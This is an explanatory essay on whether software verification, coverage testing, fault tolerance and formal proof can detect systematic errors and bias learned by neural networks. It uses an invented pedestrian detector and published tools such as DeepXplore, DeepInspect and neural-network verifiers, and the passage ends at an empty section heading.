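# Whether conventional software verification and fault-tolerance methods detect systematic errors in trained neural networks

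## What is a systematic error, and what do conventional methods assume?

Software verification is the practice of checking that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check. Fault tolerance is the practice of building systems that keep working when some part of them goes wrong. Engineers developed both for programs that people write line by line and for hardware that wears out. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Such a network can run exactly as its engineers built it and still be repeatedly wrong about the same kind of input. Whether the older methods can find such errors depends on what has gone wrong in the network and what each method assumes.

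### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error. For instance, a wrong constant in a formula is a fault. It lies dormant until some input makes the program evaluate the formula and store a wrong number in memory, which is an error. If that number reaches a user or another machine, a failure occurs. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or doesn't use it again.

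Sources define "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a different standard, in which an error can also be the human action that produces an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so error comes before fault. Machine learning researchers usually use "error" to mean a wrong output, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a failure. The term "systematic error" follows the machine learning usage and means an error that recurs whenever a certain kind of input or condition occurs, because it is part of the model. Bias is a systematic error whose rate or direction differs between groups of people or kinds of input.

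In the dependability scheme, a bias that enters during training would stem from a development fault, one that arises before the system goes into use. An analyst may identify that fault as the weights, the training images, or the decision to collect only those images, since the words "adjudged or hypothesized" in the definition of a fault allow any of these.

### Random and systematic failure

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control and protection systems that must work when people depend on them. The 2010 edition of its basic standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) IEC 61508, sorts failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures occur at random times because the hardware has degraded. The other kind is systematic failure, which the IEC's online vocabulary defines in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) as "failure, related in a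 deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can remove that cause. IEC (2026) lists a third edition of the standard, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026.

Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the notes to these definitions in full and points out that "random" has a narrower sense here than in statistics: "It means that your kit breaks." Any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic. In equipment with many components, random hardware failures occur at unpredictable times but at predictable rates, so engineers can include them in calculations. According to the notes, nobody can accurately predict the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. Repair without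 modification will usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place. An engineer can trigger a systematic failure at will by simulating its cause, which helps with testing if somebody has thought of that cause.

A network's learned errors are systematic, so moving a biased network to a new processor does not remove the bias. Khlaaf argues that hardware techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis do little to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. In that analysis, engineers list the parts of a system and work out what happens when each one breaks. Such techniques assume that the parts have known functions and measured failure rates. Khlaaf's argument seems right for bias in particular, because a mean time between failures does not show who is affected by the failures.

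According to the technical report ISO/TR 12489, as reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, systematic failures occur "with a probability equal to 1" when some conditions are met. Learned errors are usually observed as rates, for example misses on 30% of the images in some group. The two descriptions are compatible. If the network's weights are fixed and its arithmetic repeats exactly, it will miss the same image every time. The rate arises because images within the group differ in lighting, angle and many other conditions, and nobody knows which combination triggers the miss.

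### How a network comes by its errors

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. In his smallest example, one node computes 2x + 1 and the next replaces any negative result with zero, so that the whole network is the function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Large networks have the same ingredients in far greater numbers. The constants, here 2 and 1, are the parameters or, loosely, the weights, and in a real network nobody writes them by hand. Developers choose the arrangement of the nodes, collect n examples x with their labels y, and choose a loss ℓ, a score of how far an output lies from its label. Training then searches for weights θ that make the average loss small:

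$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This formula contains no rules about the task, so developers can specify what they want only through the examples, the labels and the loss. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning systems, lists three differences from ordinary software: behaviour is learned rather than explicitly programmed, performance depends on the distribution of the data, and failure is inherent because of uncertainty and generalisation, the step from the training examples to new inputs. Bias may arise from the average in the formula. A group that supplies 2% of the examples supplies only 2% of the terms in the sum, so weights that work badly for that group may raise the average loss only slightly.

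Suppose a company tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. The detector misses 1% of the 9,800 pedestrians on foot (98 people) and 30% of the 200 wheelchair users (60 people). Its overall miss rate is 1.58%, so it would meet an acceptance limit of 2%, even though wheelchair users make up 2% of the images and 38% of the misses.

This result can be described as worse performance for a group, but that description doesn't explain the cause. The training images may have contained too few wheelchair users for the network to fit them well.

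Reliance on a misleading cue is a different defect. Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in the training images were standing upright at zebra crossings. A network can lower its loss by responding to the stripes, or to a pair of vertical legs, instead of to people. It will then do well on any test images from the same streets, where the cue still accompanies pedestrians, and badly where either appears without the other. The affected group may be one nobody thought to list, such as people on unmarked roads.

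Class confusion occurs when a network detects something but assigns it to the wrong class. A detector that also recognises cyclists might label wheelchair users as cyclists because of the wheels, and the car would then plan badly because it expects a cyclist's speed and path. Class confusion need not disadvantage any group of people. If a network consistently labels vans as lorries, the error is systematic, but measures of fairness between groups of people would not detect it.

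An error is hardest to see when the network has correctly learned the wrong target. Suppose that the company told its annotators to mark "people walking or standing". Wheelchair users would then have no label, and a network that ignored them would reproduce its training data perfectly. A test labelled by the same annotators would count no misses among wheelchair users, so it would not record the 60 failures. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this case by defining failure in terms of the system's purpose rather than its written specification. A service may comply with its specification and still be unacceptable, and people may recognise the specification fault only from its consequences. Khlaaf similarly argues that safety has to consider the harm a system can do while meeting its specification.

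The 60 misses in the invented test could result from scarce examples, reliance on upright legs, or confusion between wheelchairs and bicycles. Detecting the disparity therefore does not identify its cause, and each cause requires a different remedy.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

Researchers have two main ways of turning "the system treats people equally" into mathematics. Group fairness compares rates. Let f(X) = 1 stand for the favourable output, such as a detection or a loan, and let G be the group to which a person belongs. For any two groups a and b, group fairness in its simplest form requires

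$$P\big(f(X)=1 \mid G=a\big) \;=\; P\big(f(X)=1 \mid G=b\big)$$

A common variant requires this equality only among cases whose correct output is 1. It suits a detector better, because there is no benefit in reporting pedestrians equally often in empty streets. Every image in the invented test contains a pedestrian, so the two versions are equivalent there. The detector fails both because it finds 99% of ordinary pedestrians but only 70% of wheelchair users.

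Individual fairness compares people in pairs and requires that similar individuals receive similar outputs:

$$D\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \;\le\; L \cdot d(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Here d measures how much two inputs differ in ways that ought to matter for the task, D measures how far apart the outputs are, and L is a constant that limits how large D may be relative to d. Most of the ethical judgment is in choosing d. For a pedestrian detector, d should presumably be small between an image of a person on foot and the same scene with the person in a wheelchair. A simpler version, convenient for testing, requires that the output stay the same when only a protected attribute such as sex or disability changes.

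One pair of inputs can show that a system violates individual fairness, but no single input can show that it violates group fairness, which is a claim about frequencies and therefore depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use. Satisfying both definitions does not guarantee that a system is useful, since a detector that never reports anybody satisfies both.

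### Four assumptions behind the conventional methods

Conventional methods rely to varying degrees on four assumptions: someone has specified the correct behaviour, runs are repeatable, the program's structure corresponds to its requirements, and redundant parts fail independently.

| Method | How it works | Assumptions it leans on |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | People or analysis tools read the program without running it | Structure corresponds to requirements; specified behaviour |
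| Coverage testing | Engineers measure how much of the program their tests have exercised | Structure corresponds to requirements |
| Testing against expected outputs | Engineers run the program and compare its outputs with correct ones | Specified behaviour; repeatable runs |
| Formal proof | A mathematical argument covers every input in a stated set | Specified behaviour; a running program that matches the one in the proof |
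| Fault injection | Engineers introduce faults and compare the result with a run without them | Repeatable runs |
| Redundant versions | Several versions compute the same thing and a vote decides | Independent failure |

Learned components most obviously strain the assumption that correct behaviour has been specified. Testers need a test oracle, a way to decide whether a test's output is correct, and Avižienis and colleagues note that for development faults the reference is generally the specification. Albarghouthi points out that when Alan Turing proved a factorial program correct in 1949, he could compare it with the mathematical definition of the factorial, but no such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi. People use deep learning for these tasks precisely because they cannot write one down. Engineers can still often state partial properties, such as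 that a small change to an image should not change its label, so Albarghouthi does not conclude that verification is hopeless.

*SoK* (2026), a study of product evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, describes the same gap for people who write requirements. A conventional claim can be a list of protocol versions and key sizes, which evaluators check entry by entry. No such list exists for a classifier, whose characteristic failures are discovered rather than specified in advance, and it remains unclear what a requirement for one should state. For the invented detector, 10,000 labelled images provide a reference for those images and no others. Even a full specification of the detector would not be enough, because, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out, proving that one component meets its specification does not settle what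 happens when components interact.

Even in ordinary software, engineers cannot always reproduce a fault's effects. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation and elusive if they cannot do so systematically, and they judge that most of the faults left in large, complex programs are elusive. Descriptions of neural networks differ on whether their behavior is repeatable. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, write that a network whose training ends before deployment has fixed weights and acts deterministically, whereas one that keeps learning in use does not. Khlaaf refers to the "non-deterministic behavior" of machine learning models in general. Much of the difference arises because Zhang and Li study controllers, while Khlaaf's examples include large language models, which commonly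 choose their words at random from a probability distribution. Repeatability matters for fault injection because a change in output is evidence of the fault's effect only if the output would otherwise have stayed the same. A bias, however, can show up as a stable rate even when individual outputs vary.

The assumption that a program's structure corresponds to its requirements gets less attention, perhaps because programmers rely on it without noticing. Safety engineers picture development as a V. On the way down, they break system requirements into more specific ones until they reach the code, and on the way back up they check and integrate the pieces. If a requirement is "brake when an obstacle is closer than 20 metres", some branch of the program implements it, a reviewer can read that branch, and a coverage tool can show whether any test has executed it. The invented detector has no branch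 for wheelchair users, and it processes their images with the same multiplications and additions as everyone else's.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) reports the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The conclusion is sound, but "probabilistic" does not quite explain it. Even a deterministic network with fixed weights can lack any place where a reviewer could look up how it handles wheelchairs.

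Redundancy is useful when the copies fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels are enough against physical faults if hardware components are assumed to fail independently. Repeating the computation can also get a system past an elusive software fault. Identical channels are useless against a solid development fault, so engineers use separately designed versions, as in N-version programming. A common-mode failure occurs when several parts fail in the same way from a shared cause. Research on neural networks was slow to address this problem. Among 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on the testing and verification of neural control software, Zhang and Li found none that focused on defence against common cause failure. Three copies of the invented detector on three separate computers would protect a car against a broken processor, but all three would agree in missing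 the same 60 wheelchair users.

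## Do code checks and coverage measures reach behaviour learned from data?

A product built around a neural network still contains a good deal of ordinary software. A training program loads the examples and adjusts the weights, and inference code runs the finished network on new inputs. Code review works on both, as do unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time, and static analysis, in which a tool searches the source text for likely mistakes without running it. These methods can find serious faults. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) points out that an arithmetic overflow or an invalid memory access can make a network produce wrong results, expose sensitive data or corrupt the system it runs on.

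These checks can occasionally catch the cause of a bias too. Suppose the company with the pedestrian detector wrote its training program to discard any box around a person that is less than one and a half times as tall as it is wide, in order to remove badly drawn boxes. Standing adults pass easily, but many wheelchair users seen from the side do not, so the network trains on very few of them. A reviewer might notice the problem, and a unit test with one picture of a wheelchair user would expose it. But if wheelchair users are scarce because the company's photographers rarely met any, the program contains no error for a reviewer to find.

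### Bugs that still produce a model

Mistakes in a training program are harder to notice than mistakes in most software. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, draw on earlier studies of real bugs and report that only a fraction cause crashes. Most are logic errors or inconsistent settings that let the program finish and produce a model.

Training adjusts the weights to lower whatever loss the program computes, even if it is the wrong loss. If a bug scales one input badly or attaches some labels to the wrong images, training fits the weights to the faulty data as far as possible, and the loss usually still falls. The developer gets a network that works, but less well than it might have without the bug.

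Every trained network makes some wrong predictions, so a wrong prediction does not prove that the program has a bug, as Ben Braiek and Khomh argue. Overall accuracy is not much better evidence, because nobody knows what accuracy a bug-free program would have reached on the same data.

Their tool, TheDeepChecker, instead checks properties that healthy training should have before, during and after the run. For example, it checks that the initial weights are small random numbers. They tested it on programs with deliberately added faults and on 20 real buggy programs, half from the question site Stack Overflow and half from bug fixes on GitHub. It detected unstable training more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger and covered more kinds of bug. Such checks help to establish that a program learns properly from its data, but if the data are biased, the program will still reproduce the bias.

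### Software verifiers on network code

A software verifier tries to prove that a condition holds for every allowed input, whereas a test checks only the inputs it runs. The user writes this condition, called an assertion, for a particular point in the program. If an allowed input violates the assertion, the verifier should return that input.

Verifiers can find faults that don't appear in a function's formula. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), is a simple function that a network may apply at each node. In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. Such tiny deviations can build up over many operations.

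In principle, a verifier can also check learned behaviour, because the weights appear as constants in the inference code. Manino and colleagues trained 16 small networks to imitate a known polynomial and ran each one on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3. They then wrote six assertions, three true and three false, around each network's worst error. Each assertion limited how far the network's output could stray from a straight-line approximation of the polynomial. The networks had learned these errors from their training data. The researchers could write assertions about them only because the polynomial gives the right answer for every input, and a pedestrian detector has no such formula.

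These assertions belong to NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks with known answers. The team gave eight established verifiers up to 900 seconds of processor time per task. On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. The most productive tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers and 121 incorrect ones, all of them reports of bugs that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. (Everyone on the team also helps to develop ESBMC, though they ran it unmodified.)

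Size was the main obstacle. The tools solved an average of 42% of the tasks on single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. Of the 96 polynomial tasks, CBMC solved 45, ESBMC solved six and the other tools solved none. Calls to the standard mathematical library also caused trouble, because many verifiers lack exact models of its functions. When the team supplied source code for those functions, one version removed nearly all of CBMC's incorrect answers on the affected tasks, but it reduced the number of those tasks that ESBMC solved.

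The tools have improved, although not steadily. In 2023, all six verifiers that Manino and colleagues ran on the first version of the benchmark gave many incorrect answers for each correct one. Tool developers fixed a large share of these before the 2024 edition of the main software verification competition, which had adopted the benchmark. Until then, nobody had noticed a mistake in one of ESBMC's proof algorithms. On the newer benchmark, ESBMC's 2025 version raised the number of correct answers from 162 to 231 but gave ten incorrect ones. Its 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no incorrect ones. A verifier can therefore report no errors because of its own faults, and for whole networks verifiers still usually give no answer.

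### Why one image can execute every line

Test coverage is a more modest aim than proof. It matters because a test can't reveal a fault in code it never ran. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that they take, such as the true and false sides of each "if". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation authorities expect for the most critical flight software, also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "if the car is moving and an obstacle is close, brake", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

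A basic feed-forward network, in which information passes from layer to layer without looping back, needs only a few lines of inference code:

```
function classify(image):
    a = image
    for each hidden layer with weights W and constants b:
        z = W · a + b
        a = max(0, z)        # applied to every neuron
    scores = W_out · a + b_out
    return the class with the highest score
```

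Every image runs every line of the program and repeats the loop once per hidden layer. Apart from picking the highest score, the only decision is inside max, which returns either zero or z. A single image will normally produce positive values at some neurons and negative values at others, so it exercises both outcomes. MC/DC adds nothing here because that decision contains only one condition. One picture of a person on foot would give the invented detector full coverage of this code, even if none of the tests included a wheelchair user.

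Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of code in each of 15 networks, which were built for tasks such as recognising objects, steering a car and detecting malware. Tian (2021), in *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, concludes that statement, branch and MC/DC coverage "do not work for DNNs [deep neural networks] at all". That is fair for the network itself, but the code around it, which might reject a blurred image or decide when to brake, has ordinary branches, and coverage is as informative there as in any other program.

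### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a threshold. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t the threshold, then

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T)=\frac{\left|\{\,n\in N : \text{out}(n,x)>t \text{ for at least one } x\in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

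The formula in Pei and colleagues' paper says "for all", but their text makes clear that they meant "at least one", and *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing, defines the measure that way. At a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that had executed every line activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues took this as evidence that neuron coverage is a much better measure. It shows that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy, but not whether the inactive neurons conceal errors.

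DeepXplore, their testing tool, starts with several networks trained for the same task and an image that all of them assign to the same class c. It picks one network j, and a neuron n that no test has activated so far, and repeatedly alters the image x to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms push network j towards a different answer from the others, and the last pushes the neuron above its threshold. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as darkening the whole picture or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. The tool needs no label because at least one network must be wrong when they disagree. However, it cannot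 find an error that all of them share.

From 2,000 starting inputs per network, DeepXplore produced between 789 and 2,000 inputs for which the networks gave conflicting outputs. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

Pei and colleagues tested the effect of neuron coverage by running the tool on handwritten digits with the coverage term switched on (λ₂ = 1) and off (λ₂ = 0). With the term on, coverage was little more than one percentage point higher, and the tool found fewer disagreements in all three runs (776 against 871 in the first). The altered images differed more from their originals, with a total pixel difference 7% to 30% larger. Pei and colleagues count this as a gain in diversity and argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because a tester can make any number of slightly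 different images that expose the same fault. That objection is reasonable, but pixel distance doesn't count distinct faults either, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher coverage uncovers more kinds of error.

Other researchers took up the idea quickly. DeepGauge, for example, divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections, counts how many sections the tests reach, and separately counts outputs outside that range. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review of the field, considered the early results promising enough to justify building automatic testing tools on such measures. By 2022 researchers were more sceptical. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which presents its own testing method, states that high coverage does not show that a testing approach is effective, and cites earlier doubts about whether raising neuron coverage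 is a meaningful goal.

DeepXplore's own figures give some support to the doubters. The complete test set of PDF documents activated 100% of the neurons in the malware detectors, yet the detectors misclassified between 3.5% and 4% of documents. Once coverage is complete, a tester can't use it to find out what kind of document is missing from the tests. The same could happen with the pedestrian detector, because thousands of pictures of people on foot might together activate all its neurons.

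### Finding confusion and bias from activations

A coverage figure gives the number of neurons that fired but not which ones. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network of 268 neurons. Each digit activated about 84 neurons on average, whether or not the pair belonged to the same class. But two digits of the same class shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, while two digits of different classes shared only 45.9.

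Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, used this lost information. They first checked whether plain neuron coverage could distinguish classes of images. For more than three quarters of the class pairs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the difference was small or negligible, and the five DeepGauge measures they tried did no better. Their tool, DeepInspect, records each neuron separately and looks for errors that affect whole classes, whereas DeepXplore looks for errors on individual images.

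DeepInspect needs access to the network's neurons and a set of images, but no correct labels. It sorts the images by the class that the network predicts. For each class C and each neuron N_i, it computes P(N_i | C), the share of the images in that class that activate the neuron. A network with 1,000 neurons thus gives every class a list of 1,000 numbers. The distance between classes a and b is the ordinary geometric distance between their lists:

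$$\Delta(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i\big(P(N_i\mid a)-P(N_i\mid b)\big)^2}$$

If two classes lie unusually close together, the network probably has trouble telling them apart, and DeepInspect reports a likely confusion. To look for bias between a and b, it measures how far each lies from a third class c. Calling these two distances d_a and d_b, it divides the gap between them by their sum:

$$\text{bias score}=\frac{|d_a-d_b|}{d_a+d_b}$$

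Suppose "baby" lies at distance 2 from "woman" and distance 4 from "man". The score is then 2/6, or about 0.33, which suggests that a baby in the picture makes the network more likely to answer "woman". Tian and colleagues observed this pattern in a network that often mistook men with babies for women. The tool averages the score over the third classes, leaving out those far from both classes in the pair, and reports the pairs with the highest averages.

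Evaluating the reports on eight networks did require labelled test images. A pair counted as truly confused or truly biased if its error score, based on the network's real mistakes on those images, was more than one standard deviation above the average. On COCO, 178 of the 3,160 class pairs were truly confused. DeepInspect's broader setting found 138 of them and raised 256 false alarms. When it reported only the top 1% of pairs, all 31 reports were correct, but it missed most of the confused pairs. For bias, 24 of the top 32 reports on COCO were correct, as were 43 of the top 51 on imSitu, a collection of pictures of activities. Picking pairs at random would have been right about one time in ten.

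DeepInspect found that the COCO network associated skiing, snowboarding and surfboarding with men and labelled some women in such pictures as men. The imSitu network tended to link indoor scenes with women and outdoor scenes with men. Three other networks, trained to resist small malicious changes to an image, all still confused cats with dogs, birds with deer, and cars with trucks. Tian and colleagues trace these confusions to the training data the three networks shared. In a preliminary attempt at repair, they added 105 pictures showing objects from confused pairs on their own and retrained the COCO network. Its confusion score for baseball bats and gloves fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

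Results were much weaker on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Even among the top 1% of reported confusions, only 21% were correct, while a simpler comparison using the weights of the network's last layer reached 32%. Accuracy also depended on the activation threshold. For thresholds between 0.4 and 0.75, the share of correct reports among the top bias results on COCO varied from 62.5% to 100%, although Tian and colleagues call accuracy stable overall in that range.

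The tool's definition of bias is also very broad. One of its highest bias scores on ImageNet was between Eskimo dogs and rapeseed in relation to Siberian huskies, simply because a husky looks more like another dog than like a yellow crop. A person still has to review the reports to decide which disparities would be unfair or dangerous.

A more basic obstacle for the invented detector is that DeepInspect compares only classes the network was trained to predict. Tian and colleagues give the example of black and brown cows, which the tool cannot test separately if the training labels call both "cow". Likewise, if a detector uses the single label "person" for people on foot and wheelchair users, DeepInspect puts the activations for both in the same list. That list leaves out the wheelchair users the detector misses, because the tool sorts images by the network's predictions.

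## What does a formal proof about a neural network establish?

Coverage figures and activation patterns both depend on the images that a tester happens to have. A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has collected, because it applies to every member of a stated set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the task with two conditions. A precondition P picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q describes acceptable outputs. The verifier must decide whether the network f satisfies

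$$\forall x:\quad P(x)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x)\big)$$

If the property fails, it has at least one counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. A proof can therefore rule out a systematic error only if the inputs on which the error occurs satisfy P and the resulting outputs violate Q.

### How a verifier bounds the output

A network with two inputs is enough to show the main methods:

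$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z) from the earlier examples. Suppose the network answers "positive" whenever f is above zero, and an engineer wants to know whether every input close to (1, 0.5) gets that answer. P then requires x₁ to be in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6], and Q requires f > 0.

Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The difference is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, so f lies in [0.6, 1.4]. This proves that the output is positive everywhere in the region.

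The range is wider than necessary, because f could equal 0.6 only if x₁ were 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second. Linear bounds avoid this because they preserve how each neuron depends on the original inputs. Since neither ReLU changes its input here, f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which gives the true range, [0.8, 1.2].

Interval bounds can be too loose to complete a proof about a deep network. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to save memory by using intervals in some parts of a network where a verifier would normally use linear bounds. This hardly changed the final bounds in two-layer networks, but it changed them by up to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

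Linear bounds are also inexact when the sum inside a ReLU can have either sign. Suppose the engineer widens the range of x₁ to [0.1, 1.1]. Then z = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.5, 0.7], and intervals give only f ≥ 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which proves nothing. A linear method encloses the bent ReLU curve between straight lines. If z runs from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the upper line is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

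With l = −0.5 and u = 0.7, the slope is 7/12. Putting this line into f gives a lower bound of about 0.38, so the output is still guaranteed to be positive.

Branch and bound tightens the result by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU passes its input on and f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ < x₂, that ReLU gives zero and f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. The true minimum is therefore 0.5. A thousand uncertain ReLUs could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, so practical tools bound each case first and split it further only when the bound is too loose.

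Exact solvers hand the same choice to general-purpose software. A mixed-integer program represents the neuron's output y with ordinary inequalities and a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le 0.7\,a,\qquad y\le z+0.5\,(1-a)$$

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats the choice between these cases as a logical "either/or" and looks for a combination of choices consistent with the arithmetic. NeuralSAT, a verifier that works this way, records combinations it finds to be impossible so that it can skip whole groups of cases later.

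Interval and linear bounds are sound, because the true output always lies within the computed range, but incomplete, because that range may be too wide to settle the question. Given enough time, a complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a property holds is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that the time every known algorithm needs for the hardest cases grows exponentially with network size.

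*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that illustrates how hard verification can be. Edoardo Manino made it by turning 100 logic puzzles of a notoriously hard type into small ReLU networks. Each network has an input that violates its property exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast on such networks would therefore also solve those puzzles quickly.

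### Proving a wrong answer

The proof that f > 0 near (1, 0.5) doesn't depend on what the inputs represent. If the correct label for that region is negative, the proof is still valid, and it shows that the network is wrong at every point in the region. This might help someone who knew the correct label, since it would show that the error isn't confined to one input. But an engineer who didn't know the label would take the same proof as evidence of safety.

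The most common property in the field, local robustness, has exactly this weakness in one of its forms. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define it as the requirement that every input within a distance ε of x receive the same output as x:

$$\forall x':\quad \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;f(x')=f(x)$$

The invented pedestrian detector satisfies this requirement around a picture of a wheelchair user if it misses her in that picture and in every slightly altered copy. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a stricter version, which requires the correct class for all nearby inputs. Missing the wheelchair user violates this version if the picture is labelled correctly. But if the annotators marked only people "walking or standing", the label is "no pedestrian", and a verifier could prove the detector robust around that picture under either definition.

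### Rules that engineers could write

Verification is more meaningful when people who understand the task write the input condition P and the output condition Q. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs correspond to "clear of conflict" and to weak and strong left and right turns.

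The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the original properties. One property, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. An engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles, and the forbidden advice is one of the network's five outputs, so neither P nor Q requires labelled examples.

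In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, tools had to check ten such properties. Four applied to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Early verifiers had needed from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. Three of the 2026 tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

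Those 47 violations are evidence that proof-based methods can find errors that a network learned in training. An advisory network that breaks one of its designers' own rules clearly has a systematic error. The 139 proofs rule out only the behavior that the ten properties forbid.

### Why nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula

Such rules are mostly unavailable for images and text, and Alberti and colleagues say the field focuses on local robustness because it is still well defined there. Stating a robustness property requires a picture, a distance and perhaps a label, but no definition of what the picture shows.

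The obvious property to prove about the hypothetical detector would be that it reports a pedestrian for every image that contains one. P would then be a formula that takes pixel values and returns "true" exactly when a pedestrian is present, and a company that had such a formula could use it as the detector.

The set of realistic inputs poses a similar problem. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all combinations of those numbers look like static. How a detector labels static doesn't matter, so P should exclude it. Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will receive in use the data manifold, and note that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. Specifications usually approximate it with small regions around the training images. The proofs therefore don't cover kinds of people who are absent from those images.

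The regions are also very small. In the competition's robustness tasks for a vision transformer, a type of image network, each colour value could change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The MetaRoom benchmark uses camera movements, which are more realistic than arbitrary pixel changes, but they are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof about a picture of a person on foot covers faint noise and tiny shifts, but not a picture of the same street with the person in a wheelchair, because far too many pixels differ.

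Some researchers define realistic inputs with a second network. In one competition benchmark, a generator produces camera pictures of a vehicle from five numbers: a distance and four values for the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires the two distances to agree within a margin. This property is closer to a real requirement than robustness to pixel noise is, and five inputs are much easier to search than thousands. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples to 12. However, the generator also learned from photographs, so a proof over its pictures may not cover people and places missing from those photographs.

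### Languages for specifications

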